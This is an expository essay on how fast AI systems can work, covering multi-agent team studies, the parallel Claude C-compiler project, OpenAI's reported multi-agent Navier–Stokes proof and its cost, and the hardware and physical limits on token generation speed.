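*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations, with the same tools and instructions throughout. It also fixed the total number of steps, so the agents in a team had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone.

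Each team used one of four arrangements. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their results without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated one another in rounds. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, handed out parts of the task to the others and combined their results. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its members could exchange some messages directly.

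The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on three of the six sets. The last column gives Kim and colleagues' estimate of how many more tokens each arrangement needs than a single agent to reach the same performance.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Software repair | Planning in Minecraft | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9 | 52.2 | 56.8 | none |
| Independent | about 55 | 44.4 | 17.0 | 58% |
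| Decentralised | 60.9 | 49.4 | 33.2 | 263% |
| Centralised | 63.1 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 60.4 | 51.1 | 34.6 | 515% |

The financial tasks divide easily. In a merger assessment, one agent can read news and regulatory announcements while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another, and it often ran through its steps without going deep enough into any of them.

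The Minecraft tasks are mostly short chains of steps. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check the inventory, which all of them could already see. The three necessary steps still had to happen in order, and the team used part of its budget on messages about them.

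Difficulty alone does not explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues scored the complexity of each set from 0 to 1, and gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same score, 0.41 and 0.42. On the three sets missing from the table, the best arrangement did between 2% and 9% better than a single agent. Across all six sets, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams added little once a single agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of those cases. They used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and for command-line tasks, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

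All these figures measure success, and Kim and colleagues did not report how long the teams took. If four agents work at the same time and each takes a quarter of the steps, a team that only matches a single agent may still finish much sooner. The hybrid team, which scored 51.1% on software repair against 52.2% for one agent, could therefore be worth using when speed matters. The fixed budget also makes the Minecraft losses hard to interpret. An agent that has to share its steps with three others may run out of them, as the short chains of thought did in Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph experiments. The same agent with its full budget and three helpers might have done no worse than it did alone.

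### Critical steps

To estimate how long a team takes, researchers count critical steps, which are serial depth applied to agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this measure in its report on Kimi K2.5 (2026), a model that it trained to direct an "agent swarm". An orchestrator sends out subagents in stages and waits for the slowest one in each stage, so

critical steps = the orchestrator's own steps + the longest subagent's steps in each stage, added over all stages.

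*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a later study of agents that research questions on the web, uses the same idea and counts each use of a tool as one step. It measures speed-up as W/D, the total number of steps by all agents divided by the number of critical steps.

Suppose an orchestrator takes six steps and sends out subagents twice. In the first stage, three subagents take 4, 5 and 6 steps. In the second, two take 3 and 20. The total is 44 steps, of which 6 + 6 + 20 = 32 are critical, so the speed-up is only about 1.4. Ten more subagents in the second stage would not help unless they took over part of the 20-step job. If that job can be split among four subagents taking five steps each, the critical steps fall to 17 and the speed-up rises to about 2.6.

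The ratio can also rise without the answer arriving any sooner. If ten more subagents each repeat a five-step search that another has already done, the total rises to 94 steps and the speed-up to 5.5, but the wait is the same. For this reason, *From Delegation to Coordination* considers speed-up together with the quality of the answer, the number of critical steps and the number of tokens.

Moonshot had to guard against the same problem in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator earned a reward made up of three terms:

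reward = result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subagents.

The middle term encourages the model to try parallel work, and the last one discourages it from launching subagents that never complete anything. Moonshot reduced the weights on both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator gained nothing from extra subagents unless they improved the result.

Moonshot reported that a swarm of up to 100 subagents completed broad web research up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. This is one of the few published figures for clock time, and even this best case is far below a hundredfold speedup. The tasks suited the method, because looking up a hundred companies is a hundred nearly separate jobs. The result is the company's own, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out that Moonshot has not published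 enough about the training for others to reproduce it.

The number of critical steps is only a rough guide to time, since one step may be a lookup that takes a second and another a program that runs for an hour. The formula also applies only with enough hardware for every subagent to run at full speed.

### Why larger teams need more coordination

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New members need instruction, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Eight people form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120.

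*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in teams of agents that build web applications. As a team grew, tokens per agent fell at first because each agent had less to do, then rose once the team had more than about eight agents. The team's total token use increased throughout.

The study counted tokens, but its result also suggests how team size affects finishing time. If agents write at the same speed and rarely wait for one another, a team finishes soonest when each agent has the least to write. Beyond about eight agents, each new member would delay the others. But agents write nothing while they wait, so a team could use few tokens and still be slow. The number eight also depends on how these teams shared information, and a method that needs less discussion could support more agents.

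### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

An experiment at Anthropic used one such method. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions a processor can run. He wanted it to compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code.

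The agents had no orchestrator and sent each other no messages. Each worked on its own copy of the program and regularly merged its changes into a shared copy. Before starting a task, an agent put a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, the software that managed the shared copy accepted only one of the files, and the other agent had to pick another task.

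This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program. The agents then tried to compile Linux, which was a single large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so for a while they made no faster progress than one agent would have.

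Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler already known to work. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system ran, the selected files were not at fault. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it found the faulty one. Suppose 20 of 2,000 files trigger bugs. A random selection of 100 contains one of them on average, and another agent's selection will usually contain a different one. By halving the selection each time, an agent can isolate a single faulty file in about seven tries. This let the agents fix different bugs at once, although some files failed only in particular pairs and required a further search.

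The bugs were independent, but the original test revealed only the one that stopped the build. A person found this way to divide the work, and it required a correct compiler to compare against. A team writing something entirely new has no such reference.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three kinds of processor. The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. By the end, new features often broke old ones. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang, had reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

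The 16 agents wrote 140 million tokens. If they all ran for the full two weeks, they worked for about 5,400 agent-hours and averaged about seven tokens a second each. A model can write much faster than that, so the agents probably spent much of the time reading, running tests and waiting for builds. Carlini did not report how long one agent would have taken, so the speed-up is unknown.

### 10,000 agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

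The largest published example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof by an unreleased model that a singularity can form in a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it.

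OpenAI says it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium problems, and set agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions. Two require a proof that flows stay smooth, and the other two require a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to separate groups, so no group had to decide which side was true.

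The first success came on an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can develop a singularity even with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the large problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to start from. The agents switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available during the run.

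OpenAI's staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received one of these prompts. This method resembles the recursive self-aggregation that Rance and colleagues tested. It spreads a good idea quickly, but the next round can't begin until the previous one has produced something worth passing on. OpenAI did not say how many rounds there were or how long each lasted.

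The agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The whole effort took about 105 hours.

### How much did the number of agents help?

About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the successful group. If they had all run for the full 88 hours, the total would have been 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure is lower because the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). If the Euler group started with the first agents, its solution arrived at about hour 50. The agents who built on it then had at most 38 hours, so 10,000 of them could have done at most about 43 agent-years of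 work.

The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. Over 880,000 agent-hours, this is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, and more if fewer agents were running. Each agent sent about 270 messages on average, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a direct message. The agents evidently worked on their own most of the time, which may be why discussion did not stall such a large group.

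OpenAI reported no run with fewer agents, so the speed-up from using so many is unknown. Together the agents did a hundred agent-years of work in under four days, nearly 10,000 times what one agent could do in that time. The speed-up would be that large only if a single agent also needed to do all of that work, and much of it probably went into approaches that failed or that several groups tried at once.

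Suppose there were 50 plausible approaches, only one of which worked, and a group needed 20 hours to follow any of them to its end. A single group trying them in random order would need about 510 hours on average. Fifty groups would need 20 hours, and so would 500, unless the extra groups could split up the work within an approach. Thousands of agents might therefore have saved weeks of searching, or a few hundred might have finished just as soon. In this run, the chain of dependent steps that led to the proof took no more than 88 hours, which sets an upper limit on the task's serial depth for this model.

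The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 176 times as many, but less than twice the clock time. This comparison doesn't settle whether more agents finish sooner, because the problems differ in difficulty, and the agents working on Navier–Stokes started with the Euler solution and finished the work using a better model.

Adding more agents would also have had a limited effect on the finishing time. If formal checking had still taken 17 hours, even an instant search would have made the whole process only about six times faster, by Amdahl's law.

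OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same price. The remaining 170 billion tokens went into the Euler solution and problems the agents did not solve, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. OpenAI cut most of the unsuccessful attempts short when it moved the agents, so they are weak evidence of whether more time would have helped.

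### The proof's standing and the dispute over credit

The written proof is 165 pages long, and Lean has accepted the formal version. Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, considers a solution only after it has been in a qualifying publication for two years and has won general acceptance. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

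The rumours that prompted the run came from work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. They had worked on related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions, which contained drafts of the project, and said he did not get an answer. He added that he was not accusing anyone.

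OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and it acknowledged their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. If the model did learn something useful from a year of other people's work, the 88 hours leave out work done before 1 September. The rumours may also have saved time by suggesting that such problems were within reach.

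### Seven hundred manuscripts in October

A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with the same kind of model and arranged in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every paper came from one prompt to one agent, rather than from many agents cooperating, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful public service.

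This is the simplest form of throughput. The problems were independent, so OpenAI could give them to as many agents as its hardware could run, and the agents did not need to exchange messages or merge results. The three-hour figure measures computing effort, not clock time. ChatGPT Pro may do some of its work in parallel, and OpenAI has not published how long the agents spent on each problem.

A few results needed more than the standard procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two. One is a theorem that restricts where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, which is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The other is a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is a Millennium problem.

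The table sets these results beside the earlier projects. The agent-hours assume that every agent ran for the whole time.

| Project | Agents | Clock time | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | up to 5,400 agent-hours | just under $20,000 |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | about 5,000 agent-hours | not published |
| Navier–Stokes equations | up to about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | up to 880,000 agent-hours | "millions of dollars" |
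| A typical October result | 1 | not published | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation | not published |

Earlier, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at an older model's public rates. That is about $200 per problem, counting only successful work.

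Averages over successes leave out failed attempts. If each family answers one problem, the agents solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. If every failed attempt also used three hours of computation, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. But an agent that does not find a proof may give up early or continue for much longer, and OpenAI has not said which happened. It also has not released data on which problems the model could not solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

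Some of the apparent successes may also be wrong. At the time of the release, only 127 of the solved problems came with a formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had one. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mathematicians still have to check the rest.

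Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the evaluation, because the company has not released the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until outsiders can repeat the evaluation. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, thought that the company had tried "a lot less than maximally hard". If so, some of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems might be solved by repeated attempts or by a large group of cooperating agents like the one that worked on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI has not published a test of either approach, so we can't tell how many problems went unsolved for lack of another attempt and how many need a longer chain of reasoning than the agents produced.

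## How fast can a single chain of reasoning run?

Some of the problems OpenAI's agents left unsolved may need a longer chain of reasoning. The time a chain takes depends on how fast one copy of a model can write. A chain of ten million tokens takes about 28 hours at 100 tokens a second and just under three hours at 1,000. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner guessed, the same chain would take them about ten months of full-time work.

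### Reading the weights for every token

Each token is part of the input for the next, so the processor has to produce tokens one at a time. It also has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, because its calculating units have room for only a small part of a large model and have overwritten the first layer's weights by the time they reach the last. *LazyWeights* (2026), a study of language models on small devices, counts only two operations for each weight fetched, a multiplication and an addition. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory.

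This gives a simple upper limit on speed, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses as a first approximation:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active weights.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives 576 terabytes a second for a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, or 8 terabytes a second for each. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token (its active weights), one processor needs 12.5 milliseconds to read them, so it can write at most 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes far less time. In 4-bit form, 100 gigabytes holds 200 billion weights, which need 400 billion operations per token. At Epoch AI's figures, one processor could do these in 0.04 milliseconds, so it would be idle for more than 99% of the time.

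Two of Nvidia's older processors, the H100 and the H200, show the effect of memory well because they differ only in that the H200's memory is faster and larger. In *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?*, a guide published by a company that rents out processors, Narahari (2026) calculates that a 70-gigabyte model can generate at most 48 tokens a second on the H100 and 69 on the H200.

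Real speeds are lower than these limits. The processor must also read the numbers the model saved for earlier tokens, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. If they reach 20 gigabytes, the limit in the 100-gigabyte example falls from 80 tokens a second to 67. The model processes a prompt much faster than it writes an answer, because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance and can share one reading of the weights.

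### Splitting a model over many devices

Several processors can read different parts of the weights at the same time, but this speeds up output for a single user only if they divide up each layer. If each processor held a different group of layers instead, the one with the last layers would have to wait for all the others, and the user wouldn't get each token any sooner.

Processors that share a layer must exchange results before they can continue. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 200 exchanges per token. The table shows the highest possible speed, in tokens per second, for such a model with 100 gigabytes of active weights, running on processors that each read 8 terabytes a second. It leaves out the time for arithmetic.

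| Processors | Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 620 | 480 | 280 |
| 128 | 7,300 | 1,700 | 480 |
| Unlimited | 25,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

With slow exchanges, 128 processors are less than twice as fast as eight, and no number of processors can get past 500 tokens a second.

*LIMINAL* (2025) modelled the same trade-off for Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on up to 128 chips. With ordinary memory, 128 chips were faster than eight even when exchanges between them were much slower, because eight chips spent most of their time reading the weights. With memory at least ten times as fast, the delay in each exchange became one of the main limits on speed, and cutting it below 2.5 microseconds made the model substantially faster.

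Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, looked for the arrangement of processors that gives the highest speed at a given cost per token. According to Epoch AI, where he worked, the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size and falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A model four times as large would therefore take twice as long per token, and memory would have to be eight times as fast to halve the time. Faster memory helps less than it would under the simple limit because it doesn't speed up exchanges between processors.

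### Serving many users at once

A processor that is idle 99% of the time is expensive, so companies use each reading of the weights to write tokens for many users, which is called batching. Suppose 50 users share the processor with 100 gigabytes of active weights, and each user's text adds one gigabyte of saved numbers. The processor reads 150 gigabytes for each round of tokens, which takes about 19 milliseconds. Each user gets 53 tokens a second instead of 79, but the processor writes nearly 2,700 in total, 34 times as many as it would for one user.

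The gain in throughput can be larger for a small model. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion weights running on an Nvidia A100. Memory limits a single user to about 145 tokens a second, while the arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000. Chat services commonly allow 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a person to read along. But a reasoning model may write for hours before anybody reads the result, so a service designed around reading speed can be very slow for it.

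The company running the model chooses how many users share each reading, and this choice can matter more than the hardware. Narahari cites figures for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Nvidia took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An H100 served each user at 66 tokens a second for about $0.09 per million tokens. A newer B200, with more than twice the memory bandwidth, served each user at 55 tokens a second for about $0.02 per million. The two systems also used different software, but the B200's advantage evidently went into making tokens cheaper rather than faster.

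### What speed costs

Companies now sell faster versions of the same model at higher prices. The table lists the options for GPT-6 Astra. The prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the speed from OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and the Ultrafast figures from IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026). The last column excludes input charges, which can be large for an agent that keeps rereading its own work.

| Option | Speed compared with Standard | Price per million output tokens | Output cost of a 10-million-token chain |
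|---|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex | for work that can wait | $25 | $250 |
| Standard | 1 | $50 | $500 |
| Fast | up to 2.5 times | $100 | $1,000 |
| Ultrafast | up to 6 times | $300 | $3,000 |

A customer with $3,000 can buy one chain at up to six times the speed or six chains at the standard speed. Steinhardt estimates that hardware for k³ copies can run one copy k² times faster, which implies that a sixfold speed-up needs about 2.4 times as much hardware per token. OpenAI's price increase is considerably larger, which may reflect scarce equipment or what customers are willing to pay. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

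Anthropic's prices for speed have fallen quickly. Claude's first fast mode, on Opus 4.6, ran at 2.5 times the standard speed and cost $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5 costs $40 per million output tokens for up to 2.5 times the speed, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. The speedup applies mainly to generating the output, not to the wait before the first token.

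Paying a different provider more for the same model does not guarantee faster output. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI services, compared 11 providers of the open model MiniMax-M3 in August 2026. Narahari reports that their speeds ranged from 23.4 to 229.4 tokens a second, almost a tenfold difference, while their prices differed only 2.2-fold.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses a processor's idle arithmetic units to get more than one token from each reading of the weights. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the predicted text is already available, as text is in training. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token.

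Suppose the large model accepts each guess with probability 0.8, and the draft model guesses four tokens at a time. If a pass also yields one token of the large model's own, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4.

If each guess takes a twentieth as long as a pass through the large model, the four guesses add 20% to the time of each pass, and the speed-up is about 2.8. Longer drafts soon stop helping. Even an endless draft that took no time would average only five tokens per pass, because the large model rejects one guess in five.

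*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that in theory the method loses no quality. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the large model produces each possible text with the same probability as it would alone. The speed-up depends on how predictable the text is, so it is probably smaller where the large model does something the draft model cannot. Narahari cites a speed-up of up to 6.5 times for EAGLE-3, one of the best-known versions, but says the method helps only when few users share the processor. With a large batch, the arithmetic units have little idle time for checking guesses.

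### Smaller models and faster memory

A model can also run faster if the processor has fewer bytes to read for each token. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the reading time, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the reading further by using only some of their weights for each token. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. In a large batch, however, different users' tokens use different weights, so the processor reads most of the model anyway.

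Reading fewer bytes helps only while memory is the slowest part. *LazyWeights* tested compressed weights on two small Nvidia boards. The time per token tracked the number of bytes read on the newer board, but the amount of arithmetic on the older one. Reading fewer bytes therefore saved little time on the older board, where unpacking the compressed weights in software took 54 to 69% of the time for each token.

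Other designs keep the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster but holds much less. Each chip in the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator from NVIDIA, can read 150 terabytes a second, almost 19 times as much as a processor that reads 8. But it holds only half a gigabyte, so 100 gigabytes of weights would fill 200 of the 256 chips in a rack. The Cerebras wafer avoids most communication between separate chips.

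The Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, runs on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) claims up to 750 tokens a second and up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast ran 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Er works for Cerebras, and she compared Ultrafast's maximum speed with speeds that Artificial Analysis had measured for the other models in ordinary use.

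According to NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis tested the Groq hardware and measured 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with a text of 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service for the same model reached 870. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the Groq test used a private system before its release, while the public services were handling real customers, so the true advantage may be less than fourfold.

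The highest speed comes from a chip that can run only one model. Willison reported in February 2026 that the start-up Taalas had built such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B and that it generated 17,000 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models, so it might need a much longer chain of reasoning to solve the same problem, or fail to solve it.

### Writing many tokens at once

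Diffusion language models improve a whole block of tokens in each pass, so reading the weights once can produce many tokens even for one user. In June 2026, Inception's diffusion model Mercury 2 ranked first of 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which uses data from Artificial Analysis. Its median speed was 1,075 tokens a second, and gpt-oss-120b came second with 358. The list ranks models only by speed, so Mercury 2's size or hardware may contribute to its lead along with diffusion.

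When a model writes several tokens in the same pass, it can't choose one based on another. Suppose a sentence should end with either "Buenos Aires" or "Addis Ababa", with equal probability. A model that writes one word at a time chooses "Buenos" or "Addis" and then adds the matching word. A model that picks both words at once, each according to its own probabilities, writes "Buenos Ababa" or "Addis Aires" half the time. Fewer than one in a thousand texts with ten such pairs would be free of these errors.

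A diffusion model can reduce such errors by finalizing only the tokens with a probability close to 1 in each pass and leaving the rest for later passes. If it finalizes "Buenos" first, the next pass can supply "Aires". But each extra pass takes time, and a model that finalized one token per pass would lose its speed advantage. Speculative decoding avoids these errors because the large model checks each guess against the words before it.

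Parallel writing therefore works best for text in which many tokens are easy to predict from what is already there. In a long calculation, where each line uses the result of the line above, the model needs either more passes or enough layers to work out several lines in one pass. Liu and colleagues' theorem on diffusion suggests that extra passes may not always add useful depth.

### How long ten million tokens take

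The table converts the speeds above into waiting times. The first row uses a rough figure from Nvidia for popular agent tools, as reported by Narahari. The second and third rows use maximum speeds reported by companies.

| System | Tokens per second | Time for 10 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular agent tools | about 60 | 46 hours | Narahari |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 | 9 hours | IT之家 |
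| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 3.7 hours | OpenAI |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 2.6 hours | MEO Advisors |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 49 minutes | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 10 minutes | Willison |

If all the agents in the Navier–Stokes run worked throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, the same chain would take nearly three days.

These times exclude tool use. If an agent spends a fifth of its time waiting for programs to run, writing 14 times as fast makes the whole task only 3.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The chain would also be too long for a model to process at once. GPT-6 Astra accepts about a million tokens at a time and writes at most 128,000 in one response, so an agent would have to stop many times, summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Each summary takes time and may omit something a later step needs.

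### The physical floor

The speed of signals and transistors sets a lower limit on the time for one pass through a model. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and signals in cables cover about 20. Suppose a machine holding a large model is a metre across, and each of the 200 exchanges per token crosses it once. Each crossing takes 5 nanoseconds, so signal travel takes one microsecond per token. The shortest exchange that *LIMINAL* considers takes 200 nanoseconds, 40 times as long as the crossing.

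Calculation takes longer than signal travel in this example. A transistor can switch in a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but an addition or multiplication needs many switches in a row. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a longest chain of about 9,300 operations for a model with 100 layers and a text of a million tokens. If each operation takes one nanosecond, or about three ticks of a 3-gigahertz clock, the chain takes 9.3 microseconds. Adding the signal travel time gives roughly 10 microseconds per pass, or 100,000 tokens a second.

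This is a rough estimate for current transistors. Signals travel more slowly in the thin wires on a chip than in cables, and the estimate leaves out the time to fetch weights from even the fastest memory. But faster switches or a model with fewer layers would reduce the minimum time, and speculative decoding could produce several tokens in each pass.

If GPT-5.6 Sol has about 100 layers, which OpenAI has not confirmed, its Ultrafast version takes about 130 times as long per token as this floor, and its standard version about 1,800 times as long. The Taalas chip running Llama 3.1 8B is closer, at about 25 times the floor. That model has 32 layers, and with a short text its longest chain is about 2,400 operations, which would take at least 2.4 microseconds. The chip takes 59 microseconds per token.

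Better hardware could therefore make a single chain of reasoning much faster. At 100,000 tokens a second, the chain of 10 million tokens would take less than two minutes, but one of 10 billion would still take more than a day.

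## What limits the speed of research besides thinking?

Even at 100,000 tokens a second, an AI system has to wait when its next step depends on the result of an experiment. A research programme therefore has its own serial depth, which is the number of rounds of experiments it needs. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, and in each one researchers spend a month running an experiment and another month analysing the result and designing the next experiment. The project takes 20 months. If an AI system cuts each month of thinking to an hour, the project still takes about ten months, and by Amdahl's law even faster thinking would save almost nothing more.

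A larger laboratory can run many experiments in each round, but this reduces the number of rounds only if the researchers can tell in advance which experiments they will need. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers can double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

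A few rounds of trials may be enough for some projects. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, calculated that a mix of parallel and sequential trials brings a company higher profits, but that adding rounds beyond the second makes little difference. His trials are alternative routes to one result, whereas in much of science one experiment provides the tool or measurement that the next one needs.

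### How long experiments take

Drug development has some of the longest rounds. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a Phase 1 trial, which tests safety in a small group, typically takes several months. Phase 2 typically takes up to two years, and Phase 3, which tests the drug in a large group, takes one to four years. For drugs that people will take for a long time, companies usually also have to test whether the drug causes cancer in animals. The standard study in rats lasts two years, most of a rat's life.

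Enrolling more volunteers can shorten part of a clinical trial. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech planned the final analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial for when about 164 volunteers had fallen ill. With more than 43,000 volunteers, the trial passed that number in under four months. With half as many volunteers and the same infection rate, the companies would have waited about twice as long for those cases. But the FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers, and a larger trial would not have shortened that wait.

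AI research has shorter rounds. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a researcher at Epoch AI wrote that recent large training runs often take up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3 as an example. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, reports about 23 days for the main stage of training, on up to 512 processors. Before the final run, companies also run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

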